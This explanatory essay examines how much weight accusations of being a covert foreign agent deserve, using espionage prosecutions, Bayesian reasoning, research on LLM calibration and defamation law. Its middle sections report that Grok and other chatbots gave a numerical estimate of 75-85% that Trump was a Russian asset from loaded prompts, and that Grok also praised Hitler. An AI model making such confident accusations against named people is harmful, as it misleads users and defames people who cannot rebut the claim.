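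That gap in the agent's knowledge matters because a likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the accusation is true with how probable it is if the accusation is false. An investigator who does not know how often honest academics leave things off forms cannot tell whether an omission is suspicious. The case against Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist whom prosecutors charged in 2015, before the initiative began, failed for a similar reason. The FBI had treated his emails to colleagues in China as incriminating, but they were routine exchanges about his own research, which had been public for years. Prosecutors dropped the case once he explained this, according to Gorski and Toomey (2021).

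In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with hiding positions with Chinese institutions when he applied for a federal grant. An Energy Department official later told them that Chen had no duty to disclose the positions and that the department would probably have funded him anyway, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. Prosecutors dropped the case a year after his arrest. The US attorney in Boston wrote that her office could "no longer meet our burden of proof at trial" (Rollins, 2022, *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal*).

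The accusations had already harmed both men by then, though unequally. MIT paid for Chen's defence, while the University of Tennessee fired Hu and took him back only after his acquittal, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases against about 150 people under the initiative by December 2021. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many of the others lived abroad and might never face a court, so they can't all be assumed innocent. Ambrose notes in an article for the American Physical Society that many of the cases were uncontroversial.

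The cases against researchers went worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) counted seven failed prosecutions by September 2021, five of them dropped within two days in July. This count should be read with care. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Justice Department said it dropped the five cases because the defendants, whom it had accused of hiding military ties on visa forms, had already been detained for longer than their likely sentences. By early 2022 prosecutors had won one trial against an academic, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who was convicted of false statements and tax offences.

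*‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) describes three more cases that moved forward in one week of September 2022, none of which led to a conviction for spying. A judge threw out the fraud verdicts against Franklin Tao, a Kansas chemist, but let his conviction for a false statement stand, and an appeals court reversed that conviction in 2024. A Texas A&M researcher admitted making false statements to NASA, and a mathematician in Illinois got probation for leaving a Chinese bank account off his tax returns.

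Older cases suggest that a charge can also be weaker evidence against some groups than others. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study in the Cardozo Law Review, sampled 136 cases from 1997 to 2015 under the Economic Espionage Act, the main American law against stealing trade secrets. It found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as other defendants. The study inferred ethnicity from names and does not rule out benign causes for the gap. If the finding is right, an assistant that treats every charge alike will be too confident that Asian defendants are guilty.

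When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, it promised to weigh intent, materiality and any link to national or economic security before charging researchers. In January 2026, House lawmakers dropped language that would have revived the initiative, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). But five months later, a former federal prosecutor called the current climate "China Initiative 2.0" and said that most of the investigations had not led to charges, according to *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026).

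### When a prosecution collapses

What a failed case proves depends on why it failed. Hu's judge examined his conduct and found too little evidence to convict him. The British case against Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, ended before any court had assessed their conduct.

In April 2024, prosecutors charged both men under the Official Secrets Act 1911 with passing information to China. Both said they were innocent. The Act required proof that the information could be useful to an "enemy". In another case, which ended in convictions, the government's deputy national security adviser had given evidence that Russia was the most acute threat to British security. But he would not call China an active threat during the relevant period, 2021 to 2023. Parkinson (2025), the Director of Public Prosecutions, told Parliament that his refusal was "fatal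 to the case".

In September 2025 the prosecution offered no evidence, and the judge entered not guilty verdicts for both men, according to City AM's *Knives are out in Whitehall after Chinese espionage case collapsed*. A parliamentary committee said the handling of the case was at times "shambolic" but found no evidence of a co-ordinated high-level effort to sabotage it, according to Dunton's (2025) *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds ‘shambolic’ processes in government*.

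We can learn almost nothing about what Cash and Berry did from the collapse of their prosecution, because it failed over how an official was willing to describe China. If a user says that they "got off on a technicality", an assistant should not agree, since the phrase implies that they were guilty. It should say that they were acquitted, and that no jury heard the allegations and the men never had the chance to rebut them at trial. The National Security Act 2023 removed the "enemy" requirement for later conduct, so a future case would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

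Politics can also end a case. Defence lawyers for three Chinese scientists at the University of Michigan, charged over smuggled biological samples, alleged that Washington had negotiated with Beijing to end the prosecution, according to FDD's *U.S. Prosecution of Chinese Scientists May Have Been Abandoned in Negotiations* (2026). Sometimes the decision to charge is suspect too. At least four defendants in President Trump's second term have made an initial showing that prosecutors charged them vindictively, according to Schumer's *The Justice Department’s Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case* (2026). Neither smuggling case involved a spying charge, but both show why an assistant should look for the reason behind a charge or dismissal before drawing conclusions from it.

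### Warnings, sanctions and declassified files

In January 2022 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament about Christine Lee, a London solicitor. The alert alleged that she had knowingly interfered in politics for the United Front Work Department, a Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates influence abroad, and had arranged donations on behalf of people in China and Hong Kong. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, said the conduct was below the criminal threshold. Britain did not yet have an offence of foreign interference, so the lack of a charge was weak evidence either way.

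Lee challenged the alert before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. The tribunal dismissed her claim in December 2024, ruling that MI5 had acted lawfully in issuing the alert. In a criminal trial, a jury would instead have decided whether the prosecution had proved the allegation beyond reasonable doubt, and her lawyers could have contested the evidence in front of that jury.

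An MI5 warning is much stronger evidence than a rumour, because MI5 can intercept messages and question informants, and it risks its reputation when it names someone. But outsiders cannot see how much MI5 knows or whether it considered innocent explanations. An accurate answer about Lee would attribute the allegation to MI5, say that she has not been convicted, and give the result of her legal claim against MI5.

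Governments can also impose sanctions without a trial. British ministers need only reasonable grounds to suspect that a person meets the legal criteria. In early 2022, the United States, Britain and Canada sanctioned Oleg Voloshyn, the former Ukrainian politician who paid Gill. The American government called him a "pawn" of Russia's security service, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Nathan Gill bribery case shows UK is “soft target” for foreign interference*. Gill's later guilty plea was much better evidence of Voloshyn's payments, although Voloshyn was not a defendant in that case and did not answer the allegations there.

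Courts that review sanctions sometimes overturn them. In 2023 the European Union's General Court annulled the sanctions on the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader, because a family tie was not a sufficient basis for them.

With declassified assessments, outsiders can at least read some of the reasoning. In 1995 the American government began to release Soviet cables from the 1940s that its codebreakers had worked on in a project called Venona. One cable describes a Soviet agent with the cover name "Ales", and an analyst's note identifies him as "probably Alger Hiss", a State Department official. A jury had convicted Hiss of perjury in 1950, and he denied spying until he died. Most historians accept the identification, but a minority have proposed another official. The cable is excellent evidence that the Soviet Union had an agent called Ales, but an assistant should be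 less sure that Ales was Hiss, because that depends on matching details such as travel dates.

### Documents, tips and circumstantial clues

Files from a foreign intelligence service can expose a real agent or make an ordinary contact look like one. In 1999 a book based on a KGB archivist's notes identified Melita Norwood, an 87-year-old British woman, as a former Soviet spy, and she admitted it. In 1995 the Sunday Times reported that the KGB had considered Michael Foot, a former Labour leader, its agent. Foot denied it, sued, and received substantial damages. Intelligence officers have a motive to describe a lunch guest as a recruit, because recruits impress their superiors. A name in a file is therefore much weaker evidence than a record of what the person did.

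Rocha's case shows both the value and the limits of an unsupported allegation. In 2006 a defector from the Cuban army told Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA operative, that Rocha was spying for Cuba. According to Goodman and Mustian's *Red flags, missed clues*, Rodríguez thought this was an attempt to smear a fellow anti-communist but passed it on to the CIA, which was also sceptical.

The scepticism had some basis. Another defector had revealed that about four dozen Cubans the CIA thought it had recruited were really working for Havana, so a tip from a Cuban source could well have been a plant. Still, if the tip had a likelihood ratio of 20, it would have raised the chance that a senior official was an agent from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 per cent. That might be a good reason for the FBI to look further, but a chatbot that repeated such claims as true would be wrong about 98 times in 100.

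Circumstantial clues have misled even professional spy-catchers. In the late 1990s the FBI hunted for a Russian mole and settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. Agents who searched his home found a hand-drawn map of his jogging route through a nearby park, with times marked on it, and mistook it for a plan of sites for passing secrets. Kelley passed a lie detector test, and when a man came to his door posing as a Russian contact, he reported the visit. The investigation continued anyway, and the CIA kept him on leave for well over a year. The real mole was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent. The bureau arrested him in 2001 and later apologised to Kelley.

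An assistant that searches the web for a councillor's trips, donors and friends has much less evidence than Kelley's investigators had. If a user asks for links to China, it will also look only for those, and almost anyone with a long public career will have some.

### Why matching opinions prove little

The opinions that make people suspicious usually have several possible explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a method for comparing them called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists the plausible explanations, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits them all equally well cannot help the analyst choose between them. Heuer compared such evidence to a patient's fever, which shows that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

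A politician who repeats a foreign government's talking points might believe them, want money, not know where they came from, hope to win votes at home, or be acting under secret direction.

| Evidence | Sincere belief | Money | Ignorance | Domestic politics | Secret direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches match the government's line | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
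| Many local voters hold the same view | Possible | Possible | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| The politician held the view long before any foreign contact | Expected | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hidden payments follow particular speeches | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Messages contain orders and reports back | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |

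Users most often bring up the evidence in the first row, which does not distinguish between the explanations at all. It does make a politician somewhat more likely to be an agent than one who never mentions the subject. Suppose 80 per cent of agents of influence repeat the foreign line and 10 per cent of other politicians do. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

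Gill's case comes close to a natural experiment on whether public statements reveal who is being paid. In February and March 2019, at Voloshyn's request, he arranged for other members of the European Parliament to give interviews and comments that followed Voloshyn's scripts. The judge said there was no evidence that the British members knew about Gill's payments, and Gill told Voloshyn that one German colleague would not need "rewarding". Anybody comparing the broadcasts would have heard several politicians taking the same line and could not have told which one was being paid. The evidence that Gill was paid came almost entirely from his phone.

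The explanations can also overlap. The judge told Gill that his crime was a betrayal "whether or not you believed any of what you said". A sincere believer can take money or, like Ana Montes, spy out of conviction.

Some agents deliberately express opinions hostile to the government they serve. Rocha presented himself as a fierce anti-communist and supporter of Donald Trump, and a former business partner said Rocha was the last person he would have suspected. In 2002, as ambassador, Rocha publicly warned Bolivians against voting for Evo Morales, an ally of Fidel Castro. The warning backfired and Morales nearly won. A colleague now believes Rocha intended this. He may have, but clumsy ambassadors make the same mistake, and the speech looks like sabotage mainly to people who already know he was a Cuban agent. If both praising Cuba and attacking it count as signs of working for Cuba, then neither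 is evidence.

Heuer's method is useful for remembering innocent explanations, but there is little reason to trust its scores. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts in 2018, and those who used it were no more accurate than those who did not. If an assistant filled in the method's table and read off a verdict, the verdict would look more reliable than it was.

### Many reports from one source

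Someone who searches for an accusation will often find it on a dozen websites, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the reports are independent. Suppose an official has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an agent before any reports are considered, and five reports then make the accusation, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If five reporters reached the conclusion independently, the ratios multiply to 100,000 and the probability rises to about 99 per cent. If four of them copied the first, the combined ratio is still 10 and the probability is about 1 per cent.

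Repeated reports of the same evidence are easy to mistake for confirmation. The Associated Press investigation of Rocha appeared on the website of KTVZ, an Oregon television station, and two years later a second article by the same reporters, on the PBS site, repeated its main findings. Both describe the 2006 warning, but it came from a single defector, so the second article doesn't corroborate it. The author Jim Popkin told the reporters that, according to his intelligence sources, Rocha had been on an FBI list of possible spies since at least 2010. The AP could not confirm this, so its article adds no evidence for the list beyond Popkin's account.

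Sometimes people deliberately make a claim seem to have more support than it has. In February 2019 the Ukrainian channel 112 Ukraine broadcast an interview under the headline "MEPs condemn criminal case against Victor Medvedchuk", but Gill was the only MEP in it. People who plant false stories for assistants to find do the same on a larger scale.

An assistant has to trace each report back to whoever first obtained the information so that it doesn't count a source twice. A later article deserves extra weight only for what it adds, such as a document, a second witness or an admission. Two independent sources can also support different claims. A Cuban defector told the CIA in 1987 that Havana had two productive spies in the State Department, but he did not know their names. His information made it more likely that a spy existed, but without further details it was no stronger evidence against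 Rocha than against anyone else with similar access.

### From an account to a person

Researchers who study online propaganda have developed rules for naming those responsible. James Pamment and Victoria Smith set out such rules in *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), a guide published by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and its partner centre on hybrid threats. They divide the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence includes internet addresses and website registrations. Behavioural evidence covers how accounts act, such as whether they post in coordinated bursts. Contextual evidence concerns the content and whose interests it serves. Investigators then have to consider the legal and ethical risks of naming somebody.

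Pamment and Smith also distinguish open sources from technology companies' private data and classified intelligence. An assistant usually has only open sources. These are richest in contextual evidence, which is the kind most easily confused with a shared opinion.

Companies can go further with their own records. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped link Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). A finding like this ties accounts and campaigns to a state, but it does not show that a politician whose speeches those accounts shared knew anything about them. The Americans who helped at the Internet Research Agency's rallies in 2016 were in direct contact with its false accounts and still did not know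 who ran them.

An investigator who starts from an account and accuses a named person has to show that the account belongs to the operation, that the person dealt with whoever was behind it, and that the person knowingly accepted direction. Each step adds doubt, so if the first is 90 per cent likely and each of the others is 50 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole accusation is only about 23 per cent likely.

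Prosecutors had to make all of these links in Wei's case. Photographs and identity documents from electronic accounts showed that "Andy" was a Chinese intelligence officer. The messages and payments connected him to Wei, and Wei's remark to his friend showed that Wei understood whom he was dealing with. If investigators had only identified who was behind the account, they would have known that a Chinese intelligence officer was interested in warships, but they would have had no case against any particular sailor.

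## Can a chatbot's estimate that someone is a foreign agent be trusted?

Nobody has tested how often chatbots are right when they estimate that a person is a covert foreign agent, so an answer of "80 per cent" has no track record. In tests on other subjects, language models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. The best-known estimate of this kind, which xAI's chatbot Grok gave about Donald Trump in March 2025, needed much stronger evidence than Grok cited.

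### The Grok episode

As President Trump addressed Congress on 4 March 2025, Arizona Republic columnist EJ Montini published Grok's estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, of how likely Trump was to be a "Putin-compromised asset". Montini's prompt told Grok to use all public information since 1980 and to consider Trump's "failure to ever say anything negative about Putin" and his readiness to attack allies. Grok put the likelihood at 75 to 85 per cent, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot estimates '75-85% likelihood Trump is a Putin-compromised asset'* (2025).

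The prompt presented a false claim as fact. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in Syria, Trump had publicly blamed Putin for backing President Assad. The prompt also listed only suspicious behaviour, and its scale started at 1, so the lowest answer it allowed was ten times the illustrative base rate of 1 in 1,000 for a senior official. The loaded wording may not explain the answer, though, because one forum user reported that the number went up after removing the part about Putin and the allies.

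Grok relied mainly on evidence about Trump's finances and on his public statements. Crooks and Liars' *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot* (2025) quotes its claim that Trump turned to funding linked to Russia and other former Soviet states when he faced bankruptcies in the 1990s and 2000s. Grok supported this claim with remarks attributed to Trump's sons Donald Jr. and Eric. It also cited leaked Kremlin papers, reported by the Guardian in 2021, suggesting that Putin had approved an operation to help Trump in 2016.

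According to Al-Sibai, in *Elon's Grok Chatbot Calculates Probability That Trump Is a Russian Asset*, Grok's answer included the caveat that no "smoking gun" proved direct control, and described Trump as a possible "useful idiot" whose "ego and debts make him unwittingly pliable". But someone who helps Russia unwittingly is not its agent. The answer also listed naivety among the alternative explanations it had allowed for, although it had just used something very similar to support its conclusion. The estimate of 75 to 85 per cent therefore has no clear meaning. It might be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the Kremlin finds Trump useful, but that is a much weaker claim than that he secretly takes its orders. Trump has denied working for Russia, and Robert Mueller's investigation did not establish that his campaign conspired with the Russian government.

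Journalists and other users who repeated the question got similar answers, some as high as 90 per cent. Tech Issues Today put the same prompt to five other chatbots. ChatGPT answered 60 to 85 per cent and DeepSeek 40. Meta AI first repeated the news about Grok, then gave 80 to 85 per cent when the writer asked for an independent analysis. Gemini declined to discuss politics. Claude gave no number because the question was too speculative without classified information, and it mentioned Mueller's finding. ChatGPT and Meta AI roughly agreed with Grok, but this only weakly supports Grok's estimate, since all three probably learned from the same news coverage and Meta AI had evidently found Grok's answer. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models.

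Elon Musk, who owned xAI, did not comment publicly when the answer spread. About two weeks earlier, Grok had said that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, called that a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. The same explanation could apply to the Trump estimate, although Musk was not talking about it.

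### Working backwards from 80 per cent

Bayes' rule can show how strong Grok's evidence would have had to be. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, while an answer of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio needed to get from one to the other is

(4/1) / (1/999) = 3,996

The evidence would have to be about 4,000 times more likely to exist if Trump were an agent than if he were not. The other answers imply similar figures.

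| Answer | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 40% | About 670 |
| ChatGPT, 60–85% | About 1,500 to 5,700 |
| Grok, 75–85% | About 3,000 to 5,700 |
| Meta AI, 80–85% | About 4,000 to 5,700 |
| Grok's highest repeat, 90% | About 9,000 |

A generous estimate would give each of Grok's four main points (the funding, the sons' remarks, the Kremlin papers and the reluctance to criticise Putin) a likelihood ratio of 8. If the points were independent, the ratios would multiply to 4,096, which is just enough. But the sons' remarks are about the same money as the first point. Donald Jr. was describing Russian customers for the family's property, and Eric denies making the comment a golf writer attributed to him. Counting the money once leaves a ratio of 512 and a probability of about 34 per cent.

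The leaked papers are even weaker evidence. The Kremlin dismissed them, and some specialists doubted that they were genuine. Even if they are genuine, Putin could have wanted Trump to win without having any control over him. Leaving them out as well reduces the ratio to 64 and the probability to 6 per cent. A fair estimate would then have to include the evidence against the claim, such as the first Trump administration's expulsion of 60 Russian officials and its sale of anti-tank missiles to Ukraine, both in 2018. The 8s are guesses, but it is hard to reach 4,000 with other guesses without counting some evidence twice.

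The 44 American presidents other than Donald Trump are too few to distinguish a 2 per cent rate of covert foreign agents from a rate of 0.01 per cent. A defender of Grok could reply that 1 in 1,000 is still the wrong place to start, because there is only one Trump and no obvious group to put him in. Presidents are one possible group. None of the other 44 is known to have been a covert foreign agent, and Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a few cases, turns 0 out of 44 into 1 in 46, or about 2 per cent. An answer of 80 per cent would then need a likelihood ratio of only 180. But most of that 2 per cent comes from the formula's assumption that the chance is 50 per cent before any cases are counted.

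Forecasters routinely put odds on single elections, and we can do the same for whether a person is an agent, although some people object that he either is one or is not. Such odds express how strongly forecasters believe something, and we can check them by looking at many forecasts together. A prior for Trump can be defended in the same way, as a starting belief that others are free to dispute, provided that whoever uses it says what it is. Grok did not give a prior in its published reasoning, and it may not have had one, since a chatbot can write a plausible percentage without calculating anything. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4, now an old model, ignored base rates about as often as people do.

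### Measuring calibration

The usual way to check a forecaster's probabilities is to group similar ones and compare each group with how often the predicted events happened. Plotting those frequencies against the stated probabilities gives a reliability curve. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve is a straight diagonal line, and an overconfident forecaster's curve falls below it.

The Brier score puts a number on each answer. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

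Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. If an assistant estimates an 80 per cent chance that someone is an agent, it scores 0.04 if the person is one and 0.64 if they are not. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that the most skilled human forecasters typically score between 0.15 and 0.20.

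Those benchmarks are misleading when the predicted event is rare. Suppose one of 1,000 officials is an agent. An assistant that gives every official a 0.1 per cent chance of being the agent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.001, but its estimates don't help identify the agent. Another assistant assigns 80 per cent to the agent and to one innocent official, and zero to everyone else. It scores better, at 0.0007, despite making a serious false accusation. Its score stays low because the error is averaged with 998 easy correct answers.

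### How well models know what they know

Models are somewhat overconfident on ordinary test questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found that their stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while their accuracy averaged 79 per cent. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. In one test, the models estimated the age at which someone would die and the chance that this estimate was close. When "close" meant within a year, they gave an average chance of 34.2 per cent, while the true figure was 9.6 per cent. Models designed to reason at length before answering did much better than the others on this test overall.

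The best models can also recognise some questions they cannot answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included questions such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each had four possible answers, and the models usually stated 25 per cent, the chance of guessing correctly. Across all the questions, the two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five of the fifteen did worse than a model that guessed at random and said it was guessing. A chatbot often has no better way of knowing whether someone is a foreign agent, but that question does not come with four options, so the chatbot has no safe default like 25 per cent.

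A newer and stronger model did badly at judging something that nobody yet knew. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick unsolved mathematical problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). On the 87 problems that the researchers kept, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7 per cent and solved 9, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by saying 50 per cent every time. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since a model that picks the problems it rates as most solvable will tend to pick the ones it has overestimated. Users who ask about the people they find most suspicious may create a similar bias.

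The model's ranking of the problems was better than its probabilities. It gave a problem it solved a higher estimate than one it failed to solve about 71 per cent of the time. A chatbot might likewise tell which of two officials looks more suspicious but be far off about how likely either is to be an agent.

Forecasting is a closer comparison, because it includes politics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from a betting market, without web access. On events after the models' training, four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.216 they would have got by always giving the overall base rate. Their scores on politics ranged from 0.165 to 0.219, but there were at most 64 such questions. The best evidence in favour of asking a chatbot for a number comes from a separate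 test, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which found that strong models' stated probabilities were typically within 5 percentage points of the actual frequencies, and that their Brier scores were similar to the market's.

A model whose confidence is reliable on other questions may still be unreliable when estimating whether someone is a foreign agent. *BAS* (2026) found that leading models' confidence was reliable on multiple-choice medical questions but severely inflated on some harder tasks. Training may encourage this overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most of the influential tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing earns a higher score than answering "I don't know."

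### Questions that never resolve

An assistant's estimate that someone secretly works for a foreign government is hard to check, because most such accusations are never settled and hardly anything ever confirms that a person was not an agent. Suppose an assistant says "80 per cent" about each of a hundred people, and courts convict five of them over the next ten years. If researchers count only those five, the assistant looks too cautious, because all of them were guilty. If researchers treat the other 95 as innocent, it looks far too confident. Neither count is right, because the 95 may include both innocent people and agents whom nobody has caught.

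Researchers can still check whether an assistant's probabilities are consistent with each other. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a model two-step questions, then gave it the answer to the first step. That makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should not fall. Measured by how often the model gave the same answer when asked 16 times, its confidence fell in 31 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked the model how confident it was, its stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty, which hid the problem.

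The same kind of test would work on the Grok question without anyone knowing the truth about Trump. The probability that he knowingly takes orders from Moscow cannot be higher than the probability that he is useful to Moscow in some way, knowingly or not. If a chatbot gives about 80 per cent for both, it is probably responding to the question's tone rather than its meaning. A chatbot could pass this test and still be wrong, because its probabilities could be consistent with each other and all be too high.

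Accusations also tend to reach an assistant as hearsay, which models do not discount by much. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a description of an everyday scene and a claim about it, then added one sentence that made the claim more or less likely. The sentence moved the stated probability by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and set-up. Introducing it with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by only 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups, which included models from late 2026. Jhang does not say how large the movement should have been, and the study tested everyday scenes rather than rare events. But if a model raised its estimate by 16 points for an official who started at 1 in 1,000, it would be giving a single rumour a likelihood ratio of nearly 200.

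Models also struggle to judge the source of a claim. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed their answers slightly more for popular sources than for reliable ones, and that newer and larger models were no better at this. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models had to choose the most credible of several sources. They picked a source with impossible statistics 76 to 100 per cent of the time, but only 7 to 36 per cent of the time when it made the claim without numbers. Repetition also biases models, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that instructing them to consider it reduced the bias without removing it. Another chatbot is therefore likely to overrate a widely repeated story with a precise percentage in it, such as the story about Grok.

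### Should a chatbot give a number at all?

The main argument for giving a number is that people can check it. If Grok had written that Trump "may well be compromised", nobody could have worked out that the claim needed evidence 4,000 times more likely if he were guilty than if he were innocent. With a number, people can also see when an assistant contradicts itself or changes its estimate for no reason. For example, Grok relied heavily on Trump's "unwavering refusal to criticize Putin", but in May 2025 Trump wrote that Putin had "gone absolutely CRAZY". An assistant that had given 80 per cent in March should have given a lower figure in June, and users could have seen whether it did.

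The main argument against giving an estimate is that others may repeat it without its caveats. Grok's caveats had largely disappeared from coverage within a day or so. Al-Sibai's headline used the word "calculates", as if Grok had measured the probability. Raw Story paraphrased the answer as a 75 to 85 per cent chance that Trump "more or less works for Putin", although Grok had called him unwitting. Crooks and Liars' headline omitted the percentage and attributed the speech to a "Russian Asset". Li and colleagues warn that users tend to trust a number that looks calibrated more than its reliability justifies.

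The argument against giving an estimate is stronger when the number is high and concerns a named person. A bad election forecast is corrected on election night, but a person whom a chatbot has called 80 per cent likely to be a foreign agent may never be able to disprove it. A low number can also mislead if it seems to rule out something that nobody has investigated. A rough base rate, such as "perhaps 1 in 1,000", does much less harm because it isn't about any particular person and shows how strong the evidence would have to be.

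### How intelligence analysts express doubt

American intelligence agencies face the same problem and use fixed phrases to express probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their analysts, defines each phrase as a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
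| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately from its probability. Their confidence depends on the quality and quantity of their sources and on how well they understand the subject. Under the directive, they should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In January 2025, for instance, the CIA judged that Covid-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature, but said it had low confidence in that judgement. Grok combined the two in a single figure, 80 per cent, so readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was based on intercepted messages or on old newspaper articles.

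Phrases that express probability are easy to misread. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. People do roughly agree on the order of such phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a review of 35 of them whose average meanings rise fairly evenly from "impossible" to "definite", but the averages don't show how widely people can differ over a single phrase, as Kent's colleagues did.

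Official definitions of probability phrases don't always prevent readers from misinterpreting them. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers sentences from the United Nations climate panel's reports. The volunteers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even with its definitions in front of them. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the phrases used in American intelligence and found that readers understood them best when the numerical range appeared in brackets right after the words.

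That tendency to drift towards 50 per cent is a particular problem for these accusations. A reader who learns that a councillor is "very unlikely" to be a foreign agent may think the chance is one in four. Even the directive's lowest phrase covers nothing below 1 per cent, which is ten times the illustrative base rate for a senior official and 650 times the illustrative rate for an ordinary resident.

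## When is the accusation defamatory, and who answers for it when an AI makes it?

Falsely telling someone that a named person is a covert foreign agent is almost always defamatory. Whether the speaker is liable depends on the country, how public a figure the person is, and what the speaker knew. Courts have applied these rules to journalists for decades but have only begun to apply them to AI companies, and the early rulings differ.

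### What a claimant has to prove

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) lists five elements of defamation: the statement must be damaging, reach a third party, refer to the claimant, be understood by that third party as damaging, and cause injury. If an assistant tells a user that a councillor takes orders from Beijing, the first four are usually easy to show. One reader is enough, but it must be someone other than the councillor.

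Injury can be harder to show. Delaware presumes it for certain kinds of accusation, while Tennessee requires evidence of harm such as lost standing or emotional distress. England has required serious harm to reputation since the Defamation Act 2013. In the United States, the claimant must also show that the speaker was at fault.

### Fact, opinion and exaggeration

The law protects opinions because nobody can prove them false, but a factual claim does not become an opinion because the speaker labels it one. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "John Jones is a liar", because both imply facts that someone could check. A chatbot that writes "I think the councillor is a Chinese agent" has therefore made a factual claim, whereas one that writes that the councillor is much too friendly to Beijing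 has given an opinion.

Exaggeration can also count as opinion. In July 2019 the MSNBC presenter Rachel Maddow told viewers that One America News, a conservative channel, "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". The Daily Beast had reported that one of the channel's journalists also wrote for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The channel's owner, Herring Networks, sued, saying it had never received any money from Russia. A federal appeals court ruled for Maddow in 2021. It reasoned that she had told viewers the facts about the journalist, that they expected opinions from her, and that they would recognise the sentence as an exaggeration despite the word "literally".

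An assistant could not easily use the same defence, because its users mostly want information and it tends to answer in the same even tone whatever the subject. If it wrote that a channel "literally is paid Russian propaganda", many readers would take that as a statement of fact.

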